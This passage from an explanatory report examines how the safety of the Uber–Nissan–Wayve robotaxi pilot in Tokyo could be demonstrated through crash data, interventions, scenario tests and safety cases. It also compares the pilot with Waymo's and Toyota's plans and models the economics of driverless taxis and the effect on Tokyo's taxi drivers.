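Critics also note that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo's record shows that a driverless taxi can be much safer than human drivers, but it doesn't show that Wayve's is, because Wayve doesn't use such maps and relies much more on one learned network.

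Waymo's American crash rate also can't be compared directly with Japan's national average. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.42 per million kilometres, which is 82% below the American benchmark but almost the same as the Japanese average. This comparison could make an excellent robotaxi look mediocre, because the American figures cover busy city streets and count every car in a crash, and Waymo includes any injury that someone alleges.

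The IIHS could study only Waymo because no other company had published enough mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, which requires no mileage data for the driverless cars. If Wayve published its crashes but not its distances, outsiders could use the same method to see whether crashes at junctions, for example, made up an unusually large share, but they couldn't tell whether the cars crashed often.

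Waymo's record is also limited as a model for Tokyo because it began only after Waymo had removed the drivers. The company calls these figures a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide whether a car is ready. Wayve and its partners will need such methods too, because they have to decide before they have any driverless kilometres.

### Learning from interventions

Interventions happen far more often than crashes, so even a small fleet can collect a useful number of them. If operators took over once every 1,000 kilometres, the illustrative fleet would have about 1,100 interventions a year. It is harder to work out what would have happened if the operator had not taken over.

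If 1% of those interventions had prevented an injury crash, the software alone would have caused 11 such crashes, or 10 per million kilometres, which is 25 times the Japanese average. For the software to match the average, no more than about one intervention in 2,500 could have prevented an injury crash. So an engineer who reviews the recordings and concludes that "almost all" of the interventions were precautionary has not shown that the car is safe enough.

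The raw rate can also mislead. A company could halve its interventions by improving the software, choosing easier streets or telling operators to wait longer before they take the wheel. Waiting longer would make the rides more dangerous even though the rate would look better.

A better approach is to reconstruct each intervention in a simulator and see what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Waymo published such an analysis in 2020, covering 6.1 million miles driven with safety operators and 65,000 without. It reported 18 actual collisions and contacts, and another 29 that its simulations predicted would have occurred without the operator's intervention. More than half of these events would therefore have been missing from the crash record. The simulated events are estimates that depend on assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted, but readers could at least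 see what kinds of mistake the software was making.

Wayve could do the same with the van doors in London. It has not published a list of interventions there or in Japan, or an estimate of how many prevented a collision. Uber has not published either for the service. The companies will have this information even if they don't release it, and it is the most useful evidence a supervised pilot can produce.

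### Tests of particular situations

Testers can also set up dangerous situations on a track with dummies or in simulation. Such tests suit the Japanese standard of a "competent and careful" driver, because testers can specify what that driver could do. A UN regulation for automated driving on motorways models a careful driver who needs 1.15 seconds to notice a danger and start braking, then brakes hard. At 30 km/h, this driver would stop in a little under 17 metres. Under that model, a car at this speed fails the test if it hits a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, but even a careful driver would hit one who steps out 10 metres ahead.

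To turn test results into a crash rate, engineers need to know how often each situation occurs in traffic, f, and how often the car fails in it, p. The total is the sum over all the situations:

crash rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Suppose a taxi meets a parked van and an oncoming cyclist once every 50 kilometres, or 20,000 times per million kilometres. To keep injuries from this situation below 0.04 per million kilometres, a tenth of the Japanese average, the car must hurt the cyclist in fewer than two of every million encounters. By the same rule as before, showing this takes 3/p runs without a failure, which is 1.5 million. That is too many for a test track, but a simulator could do them, with a different width, speed, light and cyclist each time.

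The calculation is only as good as the list of situations. Uber's software in 2018 did not allow for pedestrians outside crossings, even though a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from a crossing was not an unusual case. A list for Tokyo would need to include portable shrines at summer festivals, delivery riders on the wrong side of the road and traffic guards waving red batons at roadworks, and it would still be incomplete.

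A simulator also has to predict how the real car behaves. Testers can check this by using it to predict the results of real drives that its makers have not seen, then comparing the predictions with what happened. If the simulator predicts ten hard stops in a district and the car makes thirty, 1.5 million successful simulated runs are weak evidence that the car is safe. Wayve has published detailed work on its world model, GAIA, but not the AI Driver's pass rate on a defined set of scenarios or a comparison of simulated and real results for the Leaf. Uber's public material on the service contains no such results either.

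### Putting the argument in writing

The usual way to combine all this evidence is a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each step. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. One for the Leaf might start with the claim that the car can carry passengers in three Tokyo wards without a driver, with no more risk than if a careful taxi driver were driving. Narrower claims would support this one, for example that the software handles cyclists safely, that the car can stop when a brake unit fails, and that control room staff notice a lost connection.

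A reviewer can ask what would show each claim to be false. If the companies say the software yields to cyclists, the evidence might include 1.5 million simulated encounters, 200 on a test track and every relevant intervention during the pilot. The reviewer could then ask why the simulations contained so few children, or whether the results come from the software version now in the cars. A single figure like "one million safe kilometres" is much harder to question in this way.

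Safety cases have a weakness because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had left out the dangers that caused the fire. The people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork. Independent reviewers reduce the risk of such mistakes if they have the time and authority to reject the argument, especially if they can see the raw data.

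Wayve describes a safety framework for its learned driving system on its website, and Uber has published safety guidelines that any automated car on its network must meet. These documents explain what the companies want to check. Neither company has published a full safety case for the London Mach-E or the Tokyo Leaf, or the findings of an independent reviewer, so passengers and other road users can't judge that evidence. The companies may have given more to the authorities in private, and some of it would be commercially sensitive.

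Even an excellent safety case will leave some doubt, so the size of the first driverless stage matters. If Hinomaru began with five driverless cars for three months, they would drive about 90,000 kilometres. If the safety case were badly wrong and the cars were ten times as dangerous as the Japanese average, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 0.4. With 500 cars it would be 36. Starting small therefore limits the harm if the safety case is wrong, but produces too few kilometres to prove that it is right. The companies would have to expand in steps, with someone outside the companies able to refuse each one.

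## How does the project differ from others in Japan?

The pilot's closest rival is a project by Waymo, the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO, which aims to carry passengers in Tokyo in 2027 with nobody at the wheel. Waymo has not announced an earlier stage with public passengers and a safety operator. Uber, Nissan and Wayve want to carry passengers sooner, but with a driver on board, and they have set no date for removing the driver. If both projects keep to their plans, Waymo will probably be the first to carry passengers without a driver.

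### Waymo's route to a driverless service

Waymo made its Tokyo project public in December 2024 with *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (2024). Waymo uses "road trip" to mean taking some cars to a new city to learn how people drive there, without committing to open a service. In Tokyo the cars would have to adapt to left-hand traffic and very crowded streets.

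Another plan for driverless taxis in Tokyo fell through that same month. Honda and General Motors had intended to start in the city centre in early 2026 and expand to 500 cars, but General Motors stopped funding robotaxi work at Cruise, the subsidiary developing the technology. Each of the current projects also depends on a foreign software company whose backers could stop funding it.

In April 2025 Nihon Kotsu drivers began driving Waymo's cars manually in seven Tokyo wards (Chiyoda, Chuo, Minato, Shinjuku, Shibuya, Shinagawa and Koto). Ichiro Kawanabe, GO's chairman, said in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) that they had driven on everything from wide main roads to narrow local streets to collect the data Waymo needed to adapt its software. The software later took over the driving, with Nihon Kotsu crews supervising. In September 2026 Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* said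 the software had been driving "over the past year", so the 17 months of trials in news reports include some time when a person was driving. Waymo hasn't said how far its software has driven in Tokyo or how often the crews have had to take over.

On 14 September 2026 the three companies announced an agreement to prepare a commercial driverless service for 2027, running day and night. It will start with a small fleet and grow to about 100 cars in what Waymo calls key Tokyo neighbourhoods. The agreement is about as cautious as Uber's memorandum, since it commits the companies only to preparing the service. The launch date depends on approval from national and local authorities and on Waymo's own checks of the software and the joint operations.

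Waymo wrote that the partners were working with ministries to secure the permits, but did not say whether anyone had applied for one. If the review took 11 months, as earlier ones did, the partners would have to apply by the end of January 2027 to open by the end of that year.

*Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (青山, 2026) describes how three companies will divide the work on Waymo's planned Tokyo service. GO will deal with the local taxi operators and design the passenger service. Waymo will supply the driving technology and the system that manages the cars. Nihon Kotsu, Japan's largest taxi operator, will handle daily dispatch, depots and local customer support, much as Hinomaru Kotsu will for Uber.

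One difference is that Waymo's two Japanese partners, Nihon Kotsu and GO, have close ties. Kawanabe is GO's chairman, a director of Nihon Kotsu and chair of the Japan Taxi Association, according to The Robot Report. So the head of a trade body that might have resisted driverless taxis is helping to introduce them. That could make it easier to win over other taxi companies, although they may not want a competitor's app to control the new business.

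### Is Toyota planning a separate service?

On 30 October 2026 Toyota and Waymo announced that a fleet of self-driving Toyota bZ4X electric cars would start operating in Japan in 2027. Jiji Press's *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026) described the cars as the country's first driverless taxis. Six weeks earlier, News On Japan had described the service planned by Waymo, GO and Nihon Kotsu in almost the same way.

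Toyota is probably not starting a rival service. In April 2025, it reached a preliminary agreement with Waymo to explore a new vehicle platform (Waymo, 2025). A Waymo spokesperson said then that Toyota would build the platform for Waymo's own fleet, according to Reuters' *Toyota, Waymo explore collaboration to speed up self-driving tech* (2025). In the October release, Toyota (2026) again described the car as being for "Waymo's ride-hailing service". The headline of the Japanese version, *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), refers to bZ4Xs "used for Waymo's robotaxis". Toyota's role is therefore like Nissan's in the Uber project.

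Toyota's own claim to be first is also narrower than Jiji's, covering only fully autonomous ride-hailing services in Japan "using high-volume, domestically manufactured vehicles". Waymo has been testing Jaguar I-Pace cars in Tokyo, according to Road to Autonomy's *Will Tokyo Be Waymo's First Toyota Market?*. If Waymo opened there with the imported Jaguars and added Toyota bZ4Xs later, it could have Japan's first driverless taxi service and then the first to use Japanese-built cars. Jaguar no longer makes the I-Pace, so Waymo needs another model to keep growing.

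It is unclear whether the bZ4X will join the Tokyo fleet. Toyota's release named no city or taxi company and didn't mention GO or Nihon Kotsu. News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027* reported that the partners had yet to decide where the cars would run. Tokyo would be the easiest choice, because Waymo already has trained crews and a taxi partner there. But the cars could also start elsewhere with a different operator, as a separate local Waymo service.

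The announcement also does not guarantee that passengers will ride in a bZ4X in 2027. Toyota described the first step as "initial operations to test and validate" the fleet, and said deployment in Britain and Waymo's other markets would follow in later years.

The table compares the plans as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| | Uber, Nissan and Wayve | Waymo, Nihon Kotsu and GO | Toyota and Waymo |
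|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Nissan Leaf | Jaguar I-Pace in tests, model for the service not announced | Toyota bZ4X |
| Software | Wayve AI Driver | Waymo Driver | Waymo Driver |
| Taxi operator | Hinomaru Kotsu | Nihon Kotsu | Not announced |
| Booking app | Uber | GO and Waymo | Not announced |
| Person on board | Hinomaru driver at the wheel at first | Nihon Kotsu driver in tests, nobody in the planned service | Not announced for the tests, nobody in the planned service |
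| Service area | Tokyo, districts not announced | Seven wards in tests, "key Tokyo neighborhoods" in service | Undecided |
| Current stage | Prototype and operator in place, no public rides reported | Supervised tests on public roads | Preparing the vehicle |
| Next date | Supervised public rides by the end of 2026 | Driverless public rides during 2027 | Tests in Japan during 2027 |

Nuro had begun testing in Tokyo by March. It is a potential rival to Wayve more than to Uber, because Uber could use both companies' software there. Uber competes with Waymo in Tokyo but has offered rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta since 2025. Nissan also has two routes to a driverless service, because it is testing its own system in Yokohama as well as taking part in the Tokyo pilot.

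### Maps and a driverless record

Waymo builds an HD map of a city before it opens there, and its cars compare the map with what their sensors detect. Wayve's software drives without such a map. The best argument for Waymo's method is that it has worked. By March 2026 the company's cars had driven 300 million kilometres in the United States with no driver, and they were completing over half a million trips a week. Wayve argues that a system that doesn't need such maps will reach more places.

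Waymo's recent growth weakens Wayve's argument. Waymo was operating in 10 American cities at the end of March 2026 and, by its own count, in 15 by mid-September. Preparations in those cities must have begun earlier, but the need for maps hasn't stopped Waymo from expanding. Wayve has taken its software to far more cities, but only with a person supervising, and it has yet to run a driverless taxi service.

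Wayve and Waymo have moved at about the same pace in Tokyo. Wayve first drove there around May 2025, a month after Nihon Kotsu's drivers started driving for Waymo. If Uber's first rides take place this December, Wayve will have taken about 19 months to start supervised passenger rides, while Waymo will need at least 21 months to start driverless ones. Doing without HD maps has not given Wayve an obvious lead, though Wayve may have spent much of that time waiting for a car, a taxi company or the authorities.

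Waymo's record comes from American streets, and some of what its cars meet in Tokyo will be unfamiliar. Say a share s of the driving there involves such situations and is k times as dangerous as the rest, which is as safe as in the United States. Waymo's crash rate would then change by a factor of:

1 − s + sk

Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% lower than that of American drivers, so it would have to rise to about 5.6 times its current level to match theirs. If unfamiliar situations were 20 times as dangerous as familiar ones (k = 20), they would have to make up 24% of the driving to cause that rise, which seems unlikely after more than a year of practice in the city. But if careful Tokyo taxi drivers have half the crash rate of Waymo's American benchmark, unfamiliar situations would need to make up only 9% of the driving for Waymo's rate to match theirs.

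Waymo's American record is strong evidence in its favour, but it can't replace results from Tokyo. Driving on the left is a particular concern because it affects every junction. Wayve has the advantage here because its software learned to drive in Britain, but it has no record of driverless operation.

Despite the dispute over maps, Waymo's and Wayve's designs are similar. At a press event in Tokyo in March, Waymo presented a large learned model that uses an end-to-end approach, and a safety check on each move before the car makes it. Wayve also has a learned model and a safety map, so the main technical differences are the HD map and perhaps how independent the safety check is.

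Both companies have shown that their software can drive on Tokyo streets under supervision. But without intervention figures from either, the tests don't show whose software drives better.

### Sensors and the car

Waymo's Jaguars carry 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars. The Leaf prototype also has cameras and radars, but only one lidar, which faces forward. A car with more sensors is more likely to have another view of a hazard when rain or glare affects one sensor.

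Wayve can answer that an extra sensor helps only when it detects something the others would miss, and that each one adds expense, wiring and another part that can fail. A simpler set also keeps the robotaxi close to the cars that Nissan plans to sell with Wayve's software, so data from those cars should be more useful for improving the robotaxi. Waymo has also been reducing its sensors. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, less than half as many as the previous generation, plus six radars and four lidars, which is still far more lidar than the Leaf has.

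Nobody has published a comparison of the two sensor sets on the same Tokyo streets. The pilot won't show how they compare either if Hinomaru's drivers deal with whatever the Leaf misses. Engineers could learn more by replaying recordings from a car with many lidars, removing the data from all but one lidar, and checking which hazards the software no longer detects in time.

The Leaf's other selling point is that it comes from a large carmaker, but Waymo will soon have a car from one too. Toyota will assemble the bZ4X and install Waymo's hardware in the same plant. *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ* (Pappas, 2026) describes the car as a platform for future Waymo builds. The car also comes from a country that drives on the left, so it should suit Britain as well as Japan.

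The custom bZ4X has automatic doors, which are useful in Japan because taxi drivers there usually open and close the rear door with a lever, and many passengers get out without touching it. If a passenger left the door open, a driverless taxi would be stuck at the kerb until someone shut it. Nissan has not described how the doors of the robotaxi Leaf will work. During the pilot, the Hinomaru driver can close them, so the problem could easily go unnoticed in supervised rides.

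Toyota, like Nissan, is developing its own technology as well as working with an outside supplier. Jiji Press reported that Toyota plans to start putting a self-driving system that uses its own AI in passenger cars in 2028. If that system became good enough for taxis, Toyota might eventually compete with Waymo.

### GO against Uber

Many Tokyo residents already order taxis with GO, Japan's most widely used taxi app. Its president, Hiroshi Nakajima, said in Waymo's announcement that users will be able to order both conventional taxis and Waymo's cars in the app. Uber has fewer regular taxi customers in Japan, but foreign visitors often arrive with its app on their phones.

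An app with plenty of ordinary taxis is valuable because a small robotaxi fleet can't give good service over a large area. If n free cars are at random points in an area A, the average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is:

½ √(A / n)

The seven wards where Waymo tests cover about 141 square kilometres. If 30 of its 100 planned cars were free, the nearest would be 1.1 kilometres from a passenger on average. It would take a little under six minutes to arrive at 15 km/h, with 30% added to the distance for the street layout. With 15 cars in the same area and five of them free, the wait would be about 14 minutes, and a passenger on a busy street could probably hail an ordinary taxi sooner.

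Uber and GO can avoid such waits by sending a robotaxi only when one is close and an ordinary taxi otherwise. They can also send an ordinary taxi when a trip would leave the area where the robotaxis may drive. Waymo's own app offers only Waymo's cars, which may be why the company also wants to work with GO. GO has more local customers, which should make it easier to find a passenger near each free robotaxi and reduce the time the cars spend empty.

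Uber's case rests more on having a choice of technology and on its experience abroad. It works with several developers of self-driving cars, so it could switch to another if Wayve's software disappointed. It is also already mixing robotaxis with ordinary cars in London, but that experience won't help much if too few people in Tokyo use its app.

Neither Uber nor GO has announced a public ride in these cars in Tokyo, so their customers have not yet tested either case. Uber could learn first how many people accept a Leaf when they could take an ordinary taxi. But because a Hinomaru driver would be in the front seat, Uber would learn little about how many would ride without one.

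## Could the service pay, and would it ease the shortage of taxi drivers?

The pilot will probably lose money on every ride, because each car is expensive and still needs a driver. The companies can afford these losses on a small scale as an investment in a later service without drivers. That service could make a profit if one remote supervisor can look after several cars and the cars stay busy for most of the day. Even then, the service would need a far larger fleet than anyone has announced for Tokyo to add much to the city's supply of taxis.

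### What each company stands to gain

Uber wants many developers of self-driving cars to find passengers through its app. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, compared self-driving to AI models, where people once expected a single winner but several strong competitors emerged. If self-driving goes the same way, developers will need Uber's customers more than Uber needs any one developer. But if one developer stays far ahead, it can sell rides through its own app, as Waymo already does in many American cities.

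To encourage competition among its suppliers, Uber plans to invest $10 billion over several years. Some of the money buys shares in software companies, with payments linked to milestones, and helps make Uber among the first customers to get their products. The rest supports depots, property and vehicle orders. Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said that for every dollar Uber had invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 elsewhere.

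Wayve is one of these investments. Eclipse, Balderton and SoftBank Vision Fund 2 led its $1.2 billion round in February 2026, and Microsoft, Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis invested alongside Uber and Nissan. The round valued Wayve at $8.6 billion, including the new money. The release on Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's website gives a total of $1.5 billion including Uber's milestone payments, which suggests these could come to about $300 million. The companies have not published the milestones, so it is unclear whether a launch in Tokyo would trigger a payment.

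Wayve makes money by licensing software to carmakers, and Kendall has said that launching robotaxis city by city will not be enough to spread the technology. The Tokyo pilot gives Wayve a customer, driving data from long shifts in heavy traffic, and a chance to show carmakers that its software can do more than assist a driver. The data is valuable partly because Wayve's rivals won't necessarily have it. Uber is also building a fleet of hundreds of sensor-equipped cars to record typical ride-hailing situations, but it will offer those recordings to all its partners.

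The immediate sales hardly matter to Nissan. It sells about three million cars a year, so an order for 100 Leafs would equal about a quarter of an hour's sales. Nissan is more interested in learning to build a car that other companies can run as a driverless taxi, and in the value of its Wayve shares. It also has competition for that role. Just Auto (2026) reported that Stellantis signed a non-binding memorandum with Wayve and Uber in June to explore Level 4 robotaxis.

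Hinomaru Kotsu has the most direct interest in replacing drivers because it has to recruit them. In the August announcement carried by Webull, its president, Kazutaka Tomita, mentioned driver shortages but described a company in which ordinary taxis and robotaxis each do what they do best.

Uber and Hinomaru did not disclose the financial terms of their agreement. If Uber pays a fixed fee for each car, it loses money when the cars are empty. If the two share the fares, Hinomaru bears some of that risk. The February release described a general model in which Uber would own and operate the Wayve fleets, but that can't fully apply in Tokyo, where Hinomaru is the operator.

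### How quickly does Uber expect to grow?

Uber expects to have about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on its platform by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026), a report on Uber's 4 November results. The Tokyo Leafs presumably won't count towards these totals while they carry safety operators.

Khosrowshahi gave Uber's latest target in August, when he said it had self-driving cars in seven cities and was on track for 15 by the end of the year. That count includes cities where the cars have a person at the wheel, and he named Tokyo among the coming launches. Uber therefore has a reason to start in December even with very few cars.

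The 2027 targets look modest beside an earlier ambition. S&P Global's *Mapping Uber robotaxi technology advancements* (2026) reported in April that Uber intended to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027. When Uber and Nvidia announced that figure in October 2025, they said the expansion would start in 2027, so the November target isn't necessarily a retreat. But 2,000 cars are 2% of 100,000, and it would be unwise to assume that mass production will make robotaxis cheap by next year.

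Investors also have doubts about who will pay for the cars. Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, a note for the research company Morningstar, prefers partnerships in which other companies own them. Szumski sees a growing chance that Uber will have to finance the cars itself, because Waymo increasingly enters American cities without Uber. A shortage of human drivers is usually part of the case for robotaxis, but Szumski warns that it could force Uber to adopt them before they are economical.

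### What an ordinary Tokyo taxi earns

New taxi fares took effect in central Tokyo on 20 April 2026. According to the Kanto transport bureau's fare notice (2026), companies may charge 490 yen for the first kilometre and 100 yen for every further 237 metres, which is slightly less than the maximum. At this rate, a 4-kilometre trip costs 1,790 yen for distance. Six minutes of very slow traffic would add about 400 yen, bringing the total to roughly 2,200 yen, or 2,000 yen without consumption tax.

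If the taxi makes 30 such trips in 16 hours, it earns 60,000 yen a day and covers 120 kilometres with passengers. Uber reports between the mid-20s and the low 30s for self-driving cars on its platform, so 30 trips is a reasonable figure for both kinds of taxi. If the taxi drives the same distance empty, it covers 240 kilometres in total.

Labour costs Japanese taxi companies 64.2% of their revenue, according to *TAXI TODAY in Japan 2026* (2026), a handbook from the national taxi federation, 全タク連. None of the six other industries in its comparison spends more than 42%. The taxi figure is a national average for the year to March 2024 and includes managers and mechanics, so the share for drivers alone is lower. If drivers account for 60% of revenue, a taxi that takes in 60,000 yen a day spends 36,000 yen on them, or 2,250 yen an hour over 16 hours. In this example, the remaining 24,000 yen just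 covers the car, energy, insurance, repairs, the depot and other staff, so the taxi breaks even.

### What changes without the driver

The partners have not published the extra costs of a robotaxi. The closest public price is for a different car, the Lucid that Uber plans to use with Nuro's software. Khosrowshahi put it at $70,000 to $80,000. At 150 yen to the dollar, that is about 11 million yen, perhaps 8 million more than an ordinary taxi. The difference comes to 5,000 yen a day over five years, at 320 working days a year. The example also assumes 4,000 yen a day for software and data connections, and another 3,000 yen a day for staff who help passengers and recover stranded cars once there is no driver.

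If a remote supervisor earns the same as a driver and watches n cars, each car's share of the supervisor's cost is 36,000 / n. The daily result for a driverless car, in yen, is then:

60,000 − 24,000 − 12,000 − 36,000 / n = 24,000 − 36,000 / n

| Yen per car per day | Ordinary taxi | Robotaxi with safety operator | Driverless, n = 1 | Driverless, n = 5 | Driverless, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
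| Revenue | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Driver or safety operator | 36,000 | 36,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remote supervisor | 0 | 0 | 36,000 | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Ordinary running costs | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Extra hardware | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Software and data | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Help for passengers and stranded cars | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
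| Result | 0 | −9,000 | −12,000 | +16,800 | +22,200 |

The pilot can't save labour, since every car still has a Hinomaru driver in it for the whole shift. In this example, 15 supervised cars would lose about 43 million yen a year, or $290,000. Training the operators and engineering the car would cost much more, but losses on the rides would be trivial for a company investing $10 billion.

Moving the supervisor from the car to a control room doesn't help if each supervisor still watches only one car. The driverless taxi breaks even when each supervisor watches an average of 1.5 cars. Going from one car per supervisor to five improves the daily result by 28,800 yen, while going from five to 20 adds only 5,400 yen. The government hopes that one person will eventually watch dozens of cars, but most of the financial benefit comes from the first few.

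The software determines how many cars one supervisor can oversee (n). If each car needs a supervisor's attention for three minutes an hour, five cars take up a quarter of the supervisor's time. When one of them needs help, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the other four needs it too. Twenty cars would fill the hour, leaving no time for breaks or for dealing with a collision. Several supervisors in one control room can share sudden peaks in work, but this doesn't help much if the software needs help too often.

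### Hardware, hours and slow cars

With five cars per supervisor, doubling the extra cost of the hardware to 16 million yen would cut the daily profit from 16,800 to 11,800 yen.

Short hours would hurt profits more, because an expensive car needs long hours to recover its cost. This estimate assumes that half of the ordinary running costs, such as energy and tyres, vary with hours in service and the rest are fixed. A robotaxi that worked only eight hours a day, perhaps because its permit excluded the night, would earn 30,000 yen a day and lose 3,600. Even if one supervisor could oversee an unlimited number of cars, it would only break even.

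A driverless car doesn't need to stop for a change of shift, so it might run for 20 hours a day, leaving four for charging and cleaning. But the extra hours would probably be quiet. If they brought in half as much as the others, the profit would rise only from 16,800 to 19,500 yen.

Khosrowshahi also said that self-driving cars are still somewhat slower than human drivers. If that meant 25 trips a day instead of 30, the car would lose 10,000 yen of daily revenue and most of its profit. Some passengers may also refuse to ride without a driver. The partners therefore need to measure how many trips a car completes as carefully as how well it drives.

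Fares are unlikely to be much lower at first. The transport ministry sets a permitted range in each area and companies choose a fare within it, as the ministry explained in *東京のタクシー運賃改定について* (2026). In central Tokyo the range is 480 to 500 yen for the first kilometre. Unless the ministry allowed special fares for driverless taxis, the savings would go to the taxi company and the suppliers of the app, software and car, which would have to decide how to divide them.

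Higher wages would shift the comparison in favour of driverless taxis. A 10% increase would add 3,600 yen a day to the cost of running an ordinary taxi, but only 720 yen for a driverless one if each supervisor oversaw five cars. The federation, 全タク連, lists large minimum-wage increases and a serious shortage of drivers among the industry's problems.

### Is Tokyo still short of taxis?

The number of drivers employed by Japan's taxi companies fell by a fifth, from about 291,000 in March 2019 to about 232,000 in March 2023. Many older drivers left during the pandemic, when they had few passengers, and did not return. The national average age of taxi drivers has been close to 60 since before the pandemic.

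At the end of 2025, taxi companies in central Tokyo had 54,663 drivers with an average age of 55.6, according to the Tokyo Taxi Center's newsletter (2026). Only 1,914 of them, or 3.5%, were women. Another 8,568 people drove their own licensed taxis, and their average age was 63.9. A large share of both groups will reach retirement age within 10 to 15 years.

The transport ministry's estimates for the ride-sharing scheme are a better guide to whether Tokyo has too few taxis today than the age of its drivers. In March 2024 the ministry estimated that central Tokyo was short of 1,770 taxis on weekday mornings, 2,540 in the early hours of Saturday, 1,100 on Friday and Saturday evenings and 270 around midday on Sundays. By February 2026, app data showed a shortage only on weekday mornings between 7 and 11, and that shortage had shrunk to 870 cars, according to the ministry's Tokyo office (2026).

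A week later the office raised the weekday figure to 2,080 cars and restored the three weekend periods, with 550 cars in the evenings, 1,020 in the early hours of Saturday and 135 on Sundays. According to its notice to taxi companies (2026), it had added requests from the Tokyo taxi association to the app data. The companies know their local markets, but they benefit from being allowed to run more cars, so their requests are weaker evidence of a shortage than unanswered bookings.

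App data misses people who try and fail to hail a taxi on the street. Apps account for only 20 to 25% of taxi work, although the share exceeds half at some companies, according to slides the Tokyo association presented in January 2026. Most likely, central Tokyo still has too few taxis on weekday mornings, and the late-night shortage is much smaller than it was in 2024.

### What reduced the shortage before robotaxis

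The improvement came without a single driverless taxi in service. Ride-sharing probably helped, and 東京ハイヤー・タクシー協会's *東京のタクシー2025* (2025), the Tokyo association's guide to the trade, presents it as a remedy for the shortage. It has also become much easier to qualify as a regular taxi driver, as the association's slides show:

| Date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Minimum age 21, with three years' driving experience | Minimum age 19, with one year's experience and a special course |
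| February 2024 | Compulsory geography test, about half of candidates passed | Test on safety and service, 80% pass |
| September 2025 | At least 40 hours of training over six days | At least 29 hours over three days |

Fares rose by 14.24% in November 2022, which increased drivers' earnings because most are paid partly by commission. The ministry approved the April 2026 fare increase partly to attract more drivers. Nobody has separated the effects of higher fares, easier licensing and ride-sharing, and higher fares may also have reduced demand. Together, though, these measures are a cheaper and quicker way to ease the shortage than waiting for robotaxis.

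Robotaxis are also poorly suited to the remaining shortage. In the cost example, a driverless car that worked only the four busy morning hours would lose about 14,000 yen a day, even with five cars per supervisor. It would barely break even if those hours brought in twice the average revenue. To make money, the owner would have to keep the car running through the afternoon and evening, when it would compete with human drivers. A part-time driver with a private car suits a morning peak better.

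A robotaxi fleet could still help if the number of drivers falls over the next decade, but it would have to be large. A hundred driverless cars running 16 hours a day would replace the work of about 256 full-time drivers, assuming 2,000 hours a year each. With five cars per supervisor, the fleet would need about 51 full-time supervisors and, on the assumptions above, 21 people to help passengers and recover cars. The net saving would be 184 people, or 0.3% of central Tokyo's taxi drivers.

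### Jobs and pay

Taxi companies present robotaxis as a way to cope with a shortage of drivers, and Khosrowshahi made the same argument in the March Business Wire release. The argument is convincing as long as the number of drivers is falling. If 3% of Tokyo's company drivers retired each year, about 1,600 would leave, and companies could add nearly 900 driverless cars a year without dismissing anyone. That is almost half the number Uber expects to have worldwide in 2027, so mass dismissals in Tokyo are unlikely in the next few years.

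全自交労連, a federation of Japanese taxi workers' unions, explains the shortage differently. It campaigned against opening the trade to private drivers and argued that poor pay and conditions were driving people away. On that view, companies should improve the job before looking for a substitute. The recovery in Tokyo since fares rose fits this explanation but also fits several others. In the United States, the Teamsters union has backed proposals to require a human safety operator in self-driving vehicles, which would rule out the savings in the cost example.

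In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated an 89% probability that the work of taxi drivers and chauffeurs could eventually be automated. They set no date and did not account for cost, law or passengers' preferences, so the figure isn't a forecast that 89% of taxi drivers will lose their jobs.

Pay may fall well before jobs disappear. *Drivers of disruption?* (2018), by Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, found no fall in the number of conventional taxi drivers as Uber's ordinary service spread through American cities, but the hourly earnings of those on a payroll fell by about 10%. Uber brought in more human drivers, whereas robotaxis replace them, so the effect on jobs could differ. But drivers on commission would still earn less if robotaxis took the easiest trips in the busiest districts and left them with long empty drives back from the suburbs.

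There is little evidence from cities that already have driverless taxis. On the August call, Khosrowshahi said that Uber's trip growth in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix had accelerated between the first and second quarters, and that its position in those markets was stronger than a year earlier. This suggests that driverless taxis hadn't yet shrunk Uber's business there. But one reason Krishnamurthy gave for the strong growth in the two Californian cities was that Uber had used savings on insurance to invest more in the state. Both cities also hosted World Cup matches that summer. Phoenix is the better example because neither explanation applies there, but Uber published no growth figure for it.

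Growth in trips also doesn't show whether drivers are better off. Uber can arrange more rides while each driver earns less, if fares fall or more drivers join. To measure the effect of driverless taxis, researchers would need to compare how drivers' hourly earnings after expenses changed in cities where the taxis arrived and in similar cities that had none. Uber did not report such figures on the call.

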